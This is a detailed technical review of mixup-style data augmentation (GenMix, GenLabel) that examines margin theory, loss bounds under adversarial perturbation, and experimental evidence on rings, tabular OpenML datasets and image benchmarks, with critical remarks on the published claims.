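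The boundary at 0.28 is still more accurate on new data, because examples of the wider class will often fall further out than the ten in the training set. With 30 examples of each class, the typical widest-margin boundary moves to about 0.30, and most of the disagreement disappears. With around 100 of each, the classes start to overlap, so no threshold separates the training examples and the margin argument no longer applies.

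In more than one dimension, the most accurate boundary and the widest-margin boundary can also point in different directions, and bringing them together may take an extremely large amount of data. *Provable Benefit of Mixup for Finding Optimal Decision Boundaries* (Oh and Yun, 2023) studies two Gaussian classes with means $\mu$ and $-\mu$ and the same covariance $\Sigma/\kappa$. A larger $\kappa$ means tighter, better separated classes. The most accurate boundary is perpendicular to $\Sigma^{-1}\mu$, which depends on the shape of the classes as well as their means. But when the classes are tight, all the training examples lie close to the means, and the widest-margin boundary is nearly perpendicular to $\mu$.

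For well-separated classes, Oh and Yun proved that the widest-margin direction stays a fixed angle away from the most accurate one unless the number of examples grows exponentially with $\kappa$. In the earlier example, where the two coordinates have a correlation of 0.8, the two directions are at least 27 degrees apart with 99% probability until the training set is exponentially large. They call this the curse of separability, because standard training needs more data to find the most accurate boundary when the classes are easier to tell apart.

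The number of examples mixup needs grows only with the square of $\kappa$, so it can be right for mixup to give up some margin. Sohn and colleagues treat a direction other than the widest-margin one as a failure in their third example, but in Oh and Yun's setting mixup becomes more accurate by moving away from the widest margin. Oh and Yun's result also differs from Chidambaram and colleagues' finding that the two methods agree, because it applies when there are many more examples than dimensions. It doesn't extend to every way of mixing, since methods such as CutMix, which combine parts of two inputs instead of averaging them, can converge to a boundary far from the most accurate one however much data they have.

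The two versions of GenMix favour different boundaries. With Gaussian class models and a shared covariance, the equiprobable points lie on the plane perpendicular to $\Sigma^{-1}\mu$, so they guide the classifier towards the most accurate boundary. Well-separated classes don't make this harder, since the relative error in the estimated covariance doesn't depend on the distance between them. GenMix+GAN with L2 distance ignores the covariance apart from its effect on the shape of each class manifold. For two tight clusters, it puts its equidistant points on the plane perpendicular to $\mu$, which gives the widest margin. In the example with a correlation of 0.8, that boundary is 0.5 from each mean instead of 0.39. The choice between the two versions is therefore a trade-off between accuracy and margin.

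### How many points a guaranteed margin needs

The examples above assume that training finds the classifier with the lowest loss. In *Does Data Augmentation Lead to Positive Margin?*, Rajput, Feng and colleagues (2019) assumed only that training finds some linear boundary with every point on the correct side. They asked how small the margin around the original examples could be. Without added points, it can be zero, because a boundary can pass through an example and still count as separating the classes.

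In $d$ dimensions, guaranteeing any margin requires at least $d+1$ added points. The same number is enough to guarantee the widest possible margin, but only if the widest-margin boundary is already known. If the added points must stay within a fixed distance of real examples, some datasets need at least one added point for every real one.

Random noise is a much less efficient way to place the points. If each added point is a real example moved a distance $r$ in a random direction, then with probability at least $1-\delta$ the guaranteed margin is no more than

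$$r\sqrt{\frac{2\ln N+2\ln(1/\delta)}{d}},$$

where $N$ is the number of added points. For CIFAR-10 images, where $d$ is 3,072, even a million noisy copies guarantee at most about a tenth of $r$, with 95% probability. Guaranteeing a margin close to $r$ would take more than $10^{600}$ copies.

Larger noise helps up to a point. Random directions in high dimensions are nearly parallel to the boundary, so most noisy copies stay on the correct side even when $r$ is several times the widest margin. Rajput and colleagues showed that if $r$ is well chosen, the number of copies needed grows only polynomially with the dimension. But once $r$ exceeds a constant times $\sqrt d$ times the widest margin, no linear boundary separates the noisy copies of different classes.

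This supports placing points deliberately, as GenMix does. The $d+1$ construction requires knowing where the boundary should be, and GenMix's class models estimate this. Soft labels reduce the number of points needed from $d+1$ to $d$, because $d$ equiprobable points in general position on a flat boundary determine it if the classifier fits their even labels exactly. Using only the line between two class means would supply one such point, whereas CIFAR-10 images need 3,072. If the class models are wrong, well-chosen points will fix the boundary just as firmly in the wrong place.

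Rajput and colleagues extended their results to nonlinear classifiers that give the same label throughout small regions spanned by nearby examples of one class. Nearest-neighbor classifiers have this property, but deep networks don't necessarily, so the guarantee doesn't carry over to the networks people use for photographs.

### Correct soft labels leave the ideal boundary where it was

The theory so far concerns limited training sets. A different question is whether added points would change the best classifier if data were unlimited. Guéneau, Celisse and Delange (2026), in *Local data augmentation for imbalanced binary classification*, derived a formula that answers it. Let $N_c$ be the number of real examples of class $c$, and let $A_c$ be the number of added ones, with density $g_c$. The logarithm of the odds in favor of class 1 at $x$ then changes by

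$$S(x)=\ln\left(1+\frac{A_1}{N_1}\frac{g_1(x)}{p_1(x)}\right)-\ln\left(1+\frac{A_0}{N_0}\frac{g_0(x)}{p_0(x)}\right).$$

If the added examples have the same distribution as the real ones, $S$ is the same everywhere. Adding examples of a rare class this way is equivalent to changing the classifier's threshold and can't change which of two inputs looks more like class 1. If the added examples are concentrated in one region, $S$ varies and the boundary can change shape.

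Guéneau and colleagues consider added points with ordinary labels, but the formula also covers soft ones. Cross-entropy treats a point with 70% of its label on class 1 as 0.7 of a class 1 example and 0.3 of a class 0 example. Suppose the classes are balanced, with $N$ real examples each, and GenMix adds $A$ points with density $g$. If the density model is right, class 1's share of the label at $x$ is $p_1/(p_0+p_1)$, so both logarithms in the formula become

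$$\ln\left(1+\frac{A}{N}\frac{g(x)}{p_0(x)+p_1(x)}\right).$$

They cancel, and $S$ is zero everywhere. Correctly labelled points don't move the ideal boundary, regardless of where they are or how many there are. The same is true of GenLabel. Any gain in margin must therefore come from a departure from the ideal, such as a small training set, a classifier with a restricted shape, or training that stops early. This fits the third example, where standard training was approaching the same boundary, only more slowly.

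Mixup's linear labels generally change the ideal boundary. In the example with unequal spreads, class 1 has 99% of the combined density at $x=0.4$. Adding as many points as there are real examples, spread evenly between the two means and given mixup's labels, would reduce class 1's share there to about 45%, so the ideal classifier would assign that input to class 0. With equal spreads, the errors on the two sides balance and the boundary stays in the middle.

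Class imbalance, which GenMix's labels ignore, also undoes the cancellation and moves the boundary towards the common class. This lowers overall accuracy but may suit users who mainly want to catch rare cases, such as fraud or disease.

Guéneau and colleagues aim for such a shift by adding examples of each class, with ordinary labels, around training points that several classifiers find hard to decide. They work near the boundary because of a heuristic that distant points have little influence on its position. In their experiments on synthetic data, this worked better than SMOTE-like methods, which place new examples between existing ones of the same class. They measured how many rare cases the classifier caught for a given share of false alarms, but did not test whether the margin widened.

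## Mathematical evidence on loss under attack

A wide margin makes attacks harder, but researchers can also compare the training loss directly with the loss under attack. In *How Does Mixup Help With Robustness and Generalization?*, Zhang, Deng and colleagues (2020) made this comparison for mixup, which a different group had introduced. Sohn and colleagues then extended the argument to GenLabel.

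### Mixup as a move towards other examples

The cross-entropy loss on a soft label is a weighted average of the losses on ordinary labels. Mixup is therefore equivalent to a method with ordinary labels, in which each example keeps its own label but moves part of the way towards a randomly chosen training example. If every mixing coefficient is equally likely, it moves a third of the way on average.

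For short moves, a second-order Taylor expansion approximates the new loss from the classifier's behavior at the original example. With two classes, let $f(x)$ be the classifier's score for class 1, $g_i$ the probability it gives class 1 at example $x_i$, and $y_i$ the label, 1 or 0. Let $\bar x$ be the average training input and $r$ a random one. Then

$$L_{\text{mix}}\approx L+R_1+R_2+R_3,$$

where $L$ is the ordinary loss on the unmixed examples and

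$$R_1=\frac13\cdot\frac1n\sum_i (g_i-y_i)\,\nabla f(x_i)^\top(\bar x-x_i),$$

$$R_2=\frac1{12}\cdot\frac1n\sum_i g_i(1-g_i)\,\mathbb E_r\big[(\nabla f(x_i)^\top(r-x_i))^2\big].$$

$R_1$ is the change in loss as examples move towards the center of the data, and $R_2$ penalizes scores that change steeply in the directions of other examples. $R_3$ depends on the curvature of $f$, so it is zero for linear classifiers and zero almost everywhere for ReLU networks, whose units output either their input or zero. Zhang and colleagues trained logistic regression and a small network on a toy dataset of two crescents and found that the approximate loss stayed close to the exact one.

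### The attack that mixup's loss covers

Now suppose an attacker can move each example by up to $\eta$ in L2 distance. For a linear classifier with weights $\theta$ and no constant term, the same kind of expansion gives the loss on example $i$ as

$$\ell_i+\eta\,|g_i-y_i|\,\|\theta\|+\frac{\eta^2}{2}\,g_i(1-g_i)\,\|\theta\|^2,$$

where $\ell_i$ is the loss without attack. If the inputs average to zero and the classifier gets every training example right, $R_1$ is a third of the average of $|g_i-y_i|\,|f(x_i)|$. This equals the attack's first-order term when

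$$\eta=\frac{|f(x_i)|}{3\|\theta\|}.$$

The distance from an example to the decision boundary is $|f(x_i)|/\|\theta\|$, so this attack moves each example a third of the way to it. Mixup's second-order term is larger than the attack's, so the approximate mixup loss is at least as large as the approximate loss under this attack. Zhang and colleagues conclude that minimizing mixup's loss makes a classifier more robust to small attacks, which they associate with single-step methods such as FGSM. They prove a similar result for ReLU networks, where the formula gives what the distance to the boundary would be if the score kept changing at the same rate.

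But an attack that moves training examples only a third of the way to a linear boundary can't change how any of them is classified. The result bounds how much the attack can reduce the classifier's confidence, and doesn't show that the boundary is far away.

Zhang and colleagues also state the bound with one radius for all the examples. With evenly distributed mixing coefficients, this radius is a third of the shortest input's length, multiplied by $R$, the smallest absolute cosine of the angle between an input and the classifier's gradient there. In a test with 100 ten-dimensional inputs, $R$ for a small ReLU network rose from about 0.00002 to 0.061 during training, which would give a guaranteed radius of about 2% of the shortest input's length. Several examples had cosines above 0.8, so their own radii were much larger. Since $R$ is a minimum, a single example with a cosine near zero can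 make it tiny. For logistic regression, Zhang and colleagues also prove that, under further conditions, the bound holds with a radius that doesn't shrink as the dataset grows.

The proof assumes that the inputs average to zero, a condition the theorem doesn't state. The bound can fail without it. Suppose nine examples of one class are at 1, one example of the other class is at $-1$, and the classifier's score is simply $x$. Mixup's penalties add about 0.04 to the loss, but an attack of radius 1/3 adds about 0.10. Mixup adds so little because most examples of the common class are mixed with identical copies and don't move.

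### The GenLabel theorem

Sohn and colleagues study two Gaussian classes centered at $-1$ and $1$ on the first coordinate and at zero on the others. When the classes are tight, GenLabel gives almost the whole label to whichever class is more probable at the mixed point. With equal spreads, the label switches at the midpoint, so an example keeps its label only if it moves no more than half the distance to the other class. The average move is a quarter of that distance, compared with a third for mixup.

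The theorem says that

$$\tilde L_{\text{mix}}(\theta)>\tilde L_{\text{gen}}(\theta)\ge\tilde L_{\text{adv}}(\theta,\delta),\qquad \delta=A\,R\,c_x,$$

where the tildes mark second-order approximations, $\delta$ is the L2 radius of the attack, and every input has a length of at least $c_x$. If the standard deviation of one class is $c$ times that of the other, then as the classes get tighter, $A$ approaches

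$$\frac{c^2+1}{2(c+1)^2},$$

which is 1/4 for equal spreads. The theorem covers logistic regression and fully connected ReLU networks, under these conditions:

- Both classes are Gaussian, and their covariance matrices differ only in scale, with $c$ between about 0.27 and 3.73. Outside that range, $A$ is larger than mixup's 1/3.
- The variance of both classes is close to zero.
- The classifier gets every training example right.
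- Every mixing coefficient is equally likely, and labels for pairs from different classes come entirely from GenLabel ($\gamma=1$).

The last condition matters for images, where Sohn and colleagues set $\gamma$ to at most 0.15. The loss is linear in the label, so a $\gamma$ of 0.1 moves it only a tenth of the way from mixup's loss to GenLabel's.

Suppose the classes are tight clusters at $(-1,0)$ and $(1,0)$, with a vertical boundary halfway between them. Every input has length 1 and a cosine of 1, so the radius is 1/4, while the distance from each cluster to the boundary is 1. If the boundary tilts by 45 degrees, the radius falls to 0.18 and the distance to 0.71. Mixup's own bound covers radii of 0.33 and 0.24, respectively.

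The derivation of the formula for unequal spreads uses the same switching point whichever class comes first in a pair, which is correct only when $c=1$. With $c=3$, treating the two orders separately gives 9/16 for the wider class and 1/16 for the tighter one, and the published constant, 5/16, is their average. Using the average makes no difference for logistic regression on balanced, tight classes, because both classes then have the same loss. A ReLU network can be more confident about one class than the other, so for these networks the proof works only with equal spreads.

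### How the dimension enters

Zhang and colleagues write the radius as $\varepsilon\sqrt d$ for inputs with $d$ coordinates, and assume that every input has length at least $c_x\sqrt d$. The $\sqrt d$ in the radius therefore only reflects the length of the inputs and does not imply more protection in high dimensions. Sohn and colleagues omit $\sqrt d$ from both the radius and the lower bound on length.

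The dimension does matter for L-infinity attacks. An L-infinity attack of radius 8/255 can move a CIFAR-10 photograph by up to 1.74 in L2 distance. Mixup's bound covers every such attack only if each training image is at least 5.2 from the boundary, and GenLabel's bound requires a distance of at least about 7.0. The two photographs in the earlier example are about 11 apart, so a boundary between them is within about 5.5 of at least one of them.

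The number of dimensions also affects how small the variance must be. If the coordinates are uncorrelated and each has a standard deviation of 0.1, the random part of an input is typically 0.14 long in two dimensions and 1 in a hundred. A length of 1 equals the distance from the origin to a class mean, so the classes in a hundred dimensions are no longer tight in the sense the theorem requires.

Both papers also print an extra factor of $d$ in the second-order term of the attack loss for ReLU networks. They print $\delta^2d/2$, but the derivation gives $\delta^2/2$. With the extra factor, the GenLabel theorem would be false in the simple case above in three or more dimensions.

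### Whether a tighter bound makes a more robust classifier

Sohn and colleagues argue that GenLabel improves mixup's robustness because GenLabel's loss is a tighter upper bound on the loss under attack than mixup's, but this doesn't follow. Adding 5 to mixup's loss would make the bound much looser, yet training would produce exactly the same classifier.

GenLabel's bound is tighter because the method moves examples less far, so the bound covers a smaller attack. Moving examples a tenth as far would give an even lower loss, but the bound would cover an even weaker attack. If the examples aren't moved at all, the method is standard training, and its loss equals the loss under an attack of radius zero.

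The theorem also compares losses for the same classifier, but the two methods may train different classifiers. A classifier trained with mixup may not meet the theorem's condition that it classify every training example correctly, as in the experiment by Chidambaram and colleagues with three points on a line.

A lower loss can give a stronger guarantee after training. A misclassified example has a loss of at least $\ln 2$, or about 0.69, so if the average loss under attack is at most 0.07, the attack can cause errors on no more than about 10% of the training examples. GenLabel's loss is lower than mixup's for every classifier the theorem covers, so the lowest loss among those classifiers is also lower with GenLabel.

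Sohn and colleagues support the theorem with a plot for 20 examples of each class, centered on $(-1,0)$ and $(1,0)$ with a standard deviation of 0.1. They fix the norm of a linear classifier's weights at 10 and vary its direction by up to 45 degrees on either side of the best direction. GenLabel's loss is below mixup's at every angle, and the mixup, GenLabel and attack losses are all lowest at zero degrees. If training minimized the losses plotted here, mixup and GenLabel would give the same boundary and be equally robust.

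However, the plot shows the second-order approximations, which are poor when the norm is this large. The table compares them with exact losses for the same set-up without noise, so every example is at its class mean. The attack radius is 0.25 at zero degrees and 0.18 at 45 degrees.

| Loss | Approximate, 0° | Exact, 0° | Approximate, 45° | Exact, 45° |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixup | 0.0010 | 0.458 | 0.0099 | 0.353 |
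| GenLabel | 0.0005 | 0.041 | 0.0059 | 0.059 |
| Under attack | 0.0003 | 0.0006 | 0.0037 | 0.0050 |

Exact losses give the same order, but mixup's exact loss at zero degrees is nearly 500 times the approximation. The expansion uses only the slope and curvature at the original examples, where a confident classifier's loss is almost flat, so it does not capture the high loss midway between them.

The exact losses also support GenLabel more strongly than the published plot does. Mixup's exact loss is lower at 45 degrees than at zero, the best direction, because turning away from that direction makes the classifier less confident, and mixup's labels penalize confidence. GenLabel's exact loss is still lower at zero.

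This advantage depends on fixing the norm, as in the earlier margin example. If the norm is trained too, mixup's loss is lowest at a norm of about 3.5, and a little noise in the data makes zero degrees the best angle. Its loss there is 0.27, which guarantees only that the attack fools the classifier on at most 40% of the training examples. GenLabel's loss approaches zero as the norm grows, so its guarantee approaches 0%. But both classifiers have the same boundary, and the attack fools neither on any training example. GenLabel's stronger guarantee comes entirely from greater confidence, which can also cause the gradient masking described earlier.

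### GenMix and adversarial training

The theorem doesn't apply to GenMix. The proof treats each synthetic point as a training example moved towards another, and averages over the whole line between them. GenMix instead chooses points by class ratio. When the classes are tightly clustered, these points are far from every training example relative to the size of the clusters, so an expansion around the training examples gives little information about the loss there.

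In the theorem's set-up for logistic regression, a point at the origin labelled as equally likely to belong to either class has no effect, because the classifier has no constant term and so its output there never changes. A point at $(0,1)$ with the same label is more useful, because a classifier that fits the label must have a vertical boundary. This supports the margin argument for GenMix but does not bound the loss under attack.

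Zhang and colleagues suggested combining mixup with adversarial training to protect against stronger attacks. *Interpolated Adversarial Training* (2019) shows that, similarly, the combined loss is approximately at least the loss when each example undergoes the usual adversarial perturbation plus a small extra one, whose size depends on the data. To this approximation, adding mixup doesn't weaken the protection from adversarial training and may extend it slightly. This guarantee is more useful than the one for mixup alone because the main perturbation's radius is chosen in advance and doesn't depend on the classifier's boundary. Sohn and colleagues advise against relying on mixup methods alone for robustness, because adversarial training is more effective.

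## Experiments on toy, tabular and image data, with and without attack

The theorem about loss under attack doesn't apply to GenMix, so evidence that it makes classifiers robust would have to come from experiments. Sohn and colleagues report GenMix's accuracy on only three small problems, all without attack. They tested GenLabel much more widely, on tabular data and photographs, and attacked some of the resulting classifiers.

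### GenMix on rings and handwritten digits

In two of the three problems, the classifier has to separate an inner ring of points from an outer one, in two dimensions and in three. In the third, it has to tell handwritten 7s from 9s after training on 500 images of each. The table shows each method's test error rate as a percentage, with GenMix using a GAN. The figures after ± are presumably standard deviations over repeated runs.

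| Problem | Standard | Mixup | Manifold mixup | GenMix with a GAN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rings, 2D | 8.60 ± 4.84 | 7.98 ± 2.94 | 7.34 ± 1.43 | 4.90 ± 0.12 |
| Rings, 3D | 1.40 ± 0.54 | 5.22 ± 1.99 | 0.94 ± 0.75 | 0.22 ± 0.06 |
| 7 against 9 | 2.72 ± 0.20 | 2.32 ± 0.40 | 3.88 ± 0.53 | 2.13 ± 0.12 |

GenMix did best on all three. The rings should suit it, because it never mixes two examples of the same class. In three dimensions, mixup's error was nearly four times that of standard training. In two dimensions, standard training's error varied so much between runs that a run one standard deviation better than average would have had an error of 3.8%, lower than GenMix's. GenMix's advantage there may come partly from avoiding bad runs.

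The result on digits is much weaker. The MNIST test set has 2,037 images of these two digits, so GenMix and mixup differ by about four images, while mixup's standard deviation is about eight images. GenMix's lead over standard training is clearer, at about 12 images. Sohn and colleagues say they kept the training set small to show a case where GenMix has a large advantage, so the gap would probably be smaller with all the training images.

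The evidence on margins consists of plots. On rings, crescents and four Gaussian classes, GenMix's boundary looks further from the data than mixup's, but nobody measured the distances. The plots for three other toy datasets show only GenMix's boundary.

The appendix introduces these experiments as a test of accuracy and robustness, but it reports no attack on a GenMix classifier. It also gives no accuracy figures for the Gaussian version. Two years earlier, the abstract of *GAN-mixup* had claimed resistance to attacks, and the longer account of the method adds no evidence for that claim.

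### Where mixup loses accuracy

GenLabel is meant to repair mixup, and Sohn and colleagues list six datasets on which mixup was less accurate than standard training. The worst case has two pairs of rings side by side, with the classes swapped in the second pair. Accuracy there was 91.3% with standard training and 57.7% with mixup, not much better than guessing. On three tabular datasets from OpenML, a public collection, mixup was 7.7 to 12.4 percentage points less accurate.

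To check that manifold intrusion was the cause, they removed the intruding points on seven tables with balanced classes. They counted a mixed point as intruding if its nearest training example belonged to neither of the mixed classes. Removing these points raised the accuracy of logistic regression on six of the seven tables, typically by a little under one percentage point. The largest gain was on Iris, a table of flower measurements, where accuracy rose from 88.0% to 93.3%. Standard training reached 95.6%, so intrusion accounts for most, but not all, of the accuracy mixup lost on Iris.

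*Over-Training with Mixup May Hurt Generalization* provides independent evidence that mixup's labels can do harm. It found that the accuracy of mixup-trained models on several standard datasets starts to fall after many passes through the data, and that the effect is worse when the dataset is smaller. It attributes the fall to errors in the labels of mixed points, which the network fits after learning the real pattern. This supports the reason for relabelling, but not any particular method.

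GenLabel's toy demonstrations are also plots. In the one with nine Gaussian classes, Sohn and colleagues gave GenLabel the true class means instead of having it estimate them. The plot therefore shows the effect good labels can have, but not how good the labels are in the harder case where a generator has to learn the classes from a few hundred examples.

### GenLabel on small tables

The main test of that question used logistic regression on OpenML tables with fewer than 20 features and fewer than 5,000 examples. Sohn and colleagues had 133 tables after removing redundant versions. They reported results for the 82 on which a Gaussian model or a kernel density estimate, used directly as a classifier, got more than 95% of the training examples right.

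GenLabel was more accurate than mixup on 54.88% of the 82 tabular datasets and less accurate on 35.37%. It was more accurate than standard training on 47.56% and less accurate on 45.12%. The next table converts all the published percentages to numbers of datasets. AdaMixup, a method by Guo and colleagues, learns which mixtures to avoid.

| GenLabel compared with | More accurate | Equal | Less accurate |
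|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 39 | 6 | 37 |
| AdaMixup | 37 | 8 | 37 |
| Mixup | 45 | 6 | 29 |
| Mixup without intruding points | 44 | 5 | 32 |
| Gaussian model as classifier | 43 | 3 | 34 |

The last three rows add up to 80, 81 and 80 instead of 82, and the paper doesn't explain why. Its text also reports that GenLabel matched or beat mixup on more than 69% of the tables, but the published percentages give 62%.

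If each method were equally likely to win on any dataset, a sign test gives about an 8% chance of a split at least this uneven between GenLabel and mixup, and about a 90% chance for GenLabel and standard training. So GenLabel probably repairs some of the damage that mixup does on small tabular datasets, but someone who never used mixup would have little reason to start using GenLabel.

Even GenLabel's win over mixup is narrower than it should be. Cross-validation chose both the generator and the weight $\gamma$ on GenLabel's label, and the options included $\gamma=0$, which is plain mixup. If cross-validation had always picked the best option, GenLabel would never have been clearly worse than mixup. But it lost on 29 tabular datasets, which suggests that many of the differences, in both directions, are noise.

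It makes sense to leave out tables that the generator can't describe, because wrong densities give wrong labels. On Glass, a table of chemical measurements, the Gaussian model classified only 64% of the training examples correctly, and GenLabel lowered mixup's accuracy from 64.9% to 60.3%. But the filter uses training accuracy, which is a poor measure of fit for a kernel density estimate. If the estimate's bell curves are narrow enough, each training example gives its own class a high density at that point, so the model classifies nearly every training example correctly however badly it describes new ones. On one table that passed the filter, no method got more than 64% of the test examples right, so the generator had presumably memorized its training data. Accuracy on held-out examples would be a better filter, and a user could apply it before deciding whether to relabel.

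A generator that classifies well by itself also raises the question of what the second classifier adds. GenLabel beat the Gaussian model alone on 43 tabular datasets and lost to it on 34. Sohn and colleagues didn't compare GenLabel with a kernel density estimate used alone as a classifier.

GenLabel's best individual results are impressive. On one tabular dataset, GenLabel with a Gaussian model reached 86.1% accuracy, compared with 76.3% for mixup, 77.6% for standard training and 78.7% for the Gaussian model itself. On Iris, GenLabel reached 96.4%. The published percentages fit a test set of 45 flowers. At that size, GenLabel classified an average of nearly four more flowers correctly per run than mixup, but less than half a flower more than standard training.

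Relabelling also improved CutMix by 0.4 to 6.1 points on the three tabular datasets that Sohn and colleagues tried. When neural networks replaced logistic regression, GenLabel's average gain over mixup was about one point, even though the preprint lists only the 16 datasets on which GenLabel did best.

The preprint's overall comparison looked better for GenLabel than the published one. In the preprint, GenLabel beat mixup by more than half a point on 59.6% of 109 tabular datasets and trailed by more than half a point on 23.0%. But 27 of the 109 were redundant versions that the published paper removed, including extra copies of Iris, one of GenLabel's best cases against mixup.

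### Labels from a network's features

For neural networks, GenLabel doesn't model the inputs themselves. It models the features in the network's last hidden layer, where each class is more likely to form a simple cluster. The published procedure for tables is as follows:

1. Train a network in the usual way, with or without mixup.
2. Fit a density to each class's features in the last hidden layer.
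3. Average two inputs, pass the result through the network and compute every class's density at the features that come out.
4. Keep the earlier layers fixed and retrain only the final part of the network, using labels computed from those densities.

The last step limits GenLabel's defense against attacks because it leaves the earlier layers unchanged, and those layers determine how far a small change to the input moves the features. GenLabel can only move the boundary within the feature space. The preprint's version instead trained a second network from scratch on labels derived from the first network's features, so all the layers could change.

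The published paper also adds a new density model for these tests, based on nearest neighbors. It finds the distance $r_c$ from a point to the closest example of class $c$, and takes the density to be one over the number of examples in the class times the volume of a sphere of that radius. For two classes of equal size in a space with $d$ dimensions, the ratio of densities is

$$\frac{p_i}{p_j}=\left(\frac{r_j}{r_i}\right)^d.$$

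The networks had 128 units in the last hidden layer. If the formula uses all 128 dimensions, a class whose nearest example is 5% closer than another class's gets a density about 700 times higher. The labels then put almost all their weight on one class, unless a small $\gamma$ keeps most of mixup's label.

### Small tables under attack

The preprint and the published paper test robustness on tabular data quite differently. The preprint used FGSM, a one-step gradient attack, and reported results on 16 datasets for logistic regression and 16 for neural networks, in each case those where GenLabel did best. On these datasets, GenLabel's robust accuracy was 5 to 15 points higher than mixup's with logistic regression and 10 to 30 points higher with neural networks.

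FGSM is a reasonable attack on two-class logistic regression but a weak one on neural networks. The choice of datasets is a problem for both. Even if GenLabel had no effect and its measured gains on 109 datasets were noise with a standard deviation of 5 points, the 16 datasets with the largest gains would show an average gain of about 8 points.

High robust accuracy can also come from a classifier that ignores its input. If 82% of the examples in a tabular dataset belong to one class, a classifier that always predicts that class gets 82% at any attack radius. In one of the network results, robust accuracy was 54.2% for standard training, 66.2% for mixup and 82.09% for GenLabel, whose standard deviation was only 0.08. A classifier that always predicted the most common class would also have a small standard deviation. Accuracy without attack would help to show whether this happened, but the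 preprint doesn't report it for this experiment.

The published paper dropped these results. It used 13 datasets, all with balanced classes, so that always predicting one class wouldn't give high accuracy. Each had fewer than 500 examples. It also replaced FGSM with the boundary attack, which needs no gradients. Sohn and colleagues trained networks with two hidden layers and set the attack radius to a tenth of the difference between the largest and smallest values in the data. They don't name the distance measure. If the columns of a table have different units and the range is calculated across the whole table, an attack of this size could change one column completely and barely change another.

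The better of two GenLabel versions, one using Gaussians and the other nearest neighbors, had higher robust accuracy than mixup on nine datasets and lower on four. A split this uneven would happen by chance more than a quarter of the time (sign test, $p\approx0.27$). Compared with standard training, GenLabel's robust accuracy was higher on seven datasets, equal on three and lower on three.

Even that $p$-value overstates the evidence for GenLabel, because the choice between its two versions appears to have been made after their results under attack were known. If mixup and both versions were equally robust and their scores differed only by chance, a GenLabel version would score best two-thirds of the time. That would give 8.7 wins out of 13, close to the nine in the paper.

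The paper gives scores for six of the 13 datasets, which Sohn and colleagues selected. Each score is the percentage of test examples that the network still classified correctly under attack.

| OpenML dataset | Standard | Mixup | GenLabel, Gaussian | GenLabel, nearest neighbor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 446 | 29.67 | 30.67 | 37.00 | 38.00 |
| 468 | 34.55 | 37.27 | 42.73 | 32.73 |
| 683 | 51.11 | 50.00 | 52.22 | 46.67 |
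| 755 | 41.05 | 36.84 | 43.16 | 43.16 |
| 763 | 64.27 | 65.07 | 61.87 | 66.93 |
| 1413 (Iris) | 68.00 | 67.56 | 71.11 | 77.33 |
| Average | 48.1 | 47.9 | 51.3 | 50.8 |

Picking the better version for each dataset raises GenLabel's average to 53.4, a gain of 5.5 points over mixup. Using either version on every dataset gives a gain of about three points, and the datasets were chosen to show the method at its best. The test sets are also tiny. The percentages for dataset 683 are consistent with 18 test examples and five runs, so GenLabel's gain there with the Gaussian model is two more correct predictions out of 90.

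On dataset 446, all the methods had at least 99% accuracy without attack and no more than 38% with it. These networks are therefore far from robust, and it is unclear whether GenLabel makes them slightly less fragile.

### Photographs under AutoAttack

For photographs, GenLabel learns the class densities while the network is training, because the features keep changing. Each step uses a batch of 128 images:

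1. Compute the mean and variance of each class's features in the last hidden layer. The model uses a single variance for all directions, so every class is a round Gaussian.
2. Blend these with the estimates from earlier batches, which get a weight of 0.9 to 0.995.
3. Mix pairs of images and compute the density of each class at the mixed image's features.
4. Split the label between the two most probable classes in proportion to their densities.
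5. Blend this label with mixup's own label, giving it a weight $\gamma$ of 0.05 to 0.15, and update the network.

Blending the estimates is necessary because a batch holds few images of each class. For CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs like CIFAR-10 but with 100 classes, a batch holds on average 1.3 images per class, and about 28% of batches have no images of a given class. The pseudocode would then divide by zero, so the real code must skip the update.

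The pseudocode also has two mistakes. It selects the two least probable classes, while the text says the two most probable, and it omits the factor of one half in the exponent of the Gaussian. If the real code omitted it too, a label that should be split 80% to 20% between two classes with equal variance would be split 94% to 6%.

Neither mistake would matter much with such a small $\gamma$. If mixup labels a point 70% cat and 30% dog, and the density model assigns cat a probability of 1, the final label with $\gamma=0.15$ is 74.5% cat. The image experiments therefore test a slight adjustment to mixup, which should have slight effects.

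The table shows accuracy under AutoAttack. TinyImageNet contains small photographs in 200 classes. Sohn and colleagues don't name the distance measure here either, but radii written this way usually refer to L-infinity distance.

| Training | MNIST, 0.1 | CIFAR-10, 2/255 | CIFAR-100, 1/255 | TinyImageNet, 1/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 48.17 ± 13.1 | 16.89 ± 0.98 | 17.19 ± 0.20 | 13.19 ± 0.19 |
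| Mixup | 55.44 ± 1.80 | 11.65 ± 1.96 | 18.44 ± 0.45 | 14.91 ± 0.48 |
| Mixup with GenLabel | 56.54 ± 1.03 | 14.32 ± 1.23 | 19.58 ± 0.71 | 15.34 ± 0.30 |
| Manifold mixup | 55.56 ± 1.53 | 18.14 ± 1.88 | 19.25 ± 0.61 | 14.78 ± 0.28 |
| Manifold mixup with GenLabel | 56.62 ± 1.31 | 18.91 ± 1.26 | 19.28 ± 1.04 | 15.19 ± 0.22 |

On CIFAR-10, mixup made the network easier to attack than standard training did. GenLabel recovered about half of the drop but still left mixup 2.6 points below standard training. Manifold mixup was 1.3 points above standard training, and GenLabel added another 0.8, but both differences are within the variation between runs.

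GenLabel improved on the method it modifies in all eight comparisons, by 0.03 to 2.67 points. That consistency is unlikely to be pure luck. However, GenLabel has two extra settings, $\gamma$ and the weight on earlier batches, whose values differ between datasets, so some tuning probably took place. The results are fair evidence that GenLabel makes mixup networks slightly less fragile.

The experiments don't show useful robustness. The attack radius on CIFAR-10 is a quarter of the one used on the public leaderboard, where the most robust model gets 75%. A classifier that always gave the same answer would get 10% on CIFAR-10 at any radius, and mixup got 11.65%.

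Even these scores may be too high. For each method, Sohn and colleagues kept the model that did best against AutoAttack, and they don't describe a separate set of images for the final test. If they chose and scored the models on the same images, luck inflates every method's score somewhat, and it inflates the scores of more variable methods more.

The models chosen for accuracy without attack trained for 200 passes through the data at a learning rate of 0.1, while the robust models trained for 50 passes at 0.001 or 0.002. On CIFAR-10 without attack, mixup with GenLabel got 96.09%, compared with 95.68% for mixup alone and 94.57% for standard training. A different network got the 14.32% under AutoAttack. Across the four datasets, GenLabel added at most 0.4 points to the accuracy of either kind of mixup without attack.

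### How the claims changed

The abstract of the January 2022 preprint claimed that GenLabel improves both accuracy and adversarial robustness, but the abstract published later that year claims only better accuracy. Likewise, the preprint's conclusion described large gains in both, while the published conclusion mentions only accuracy. The published paper also added the warning against relying on mixup methods alone for robustness.

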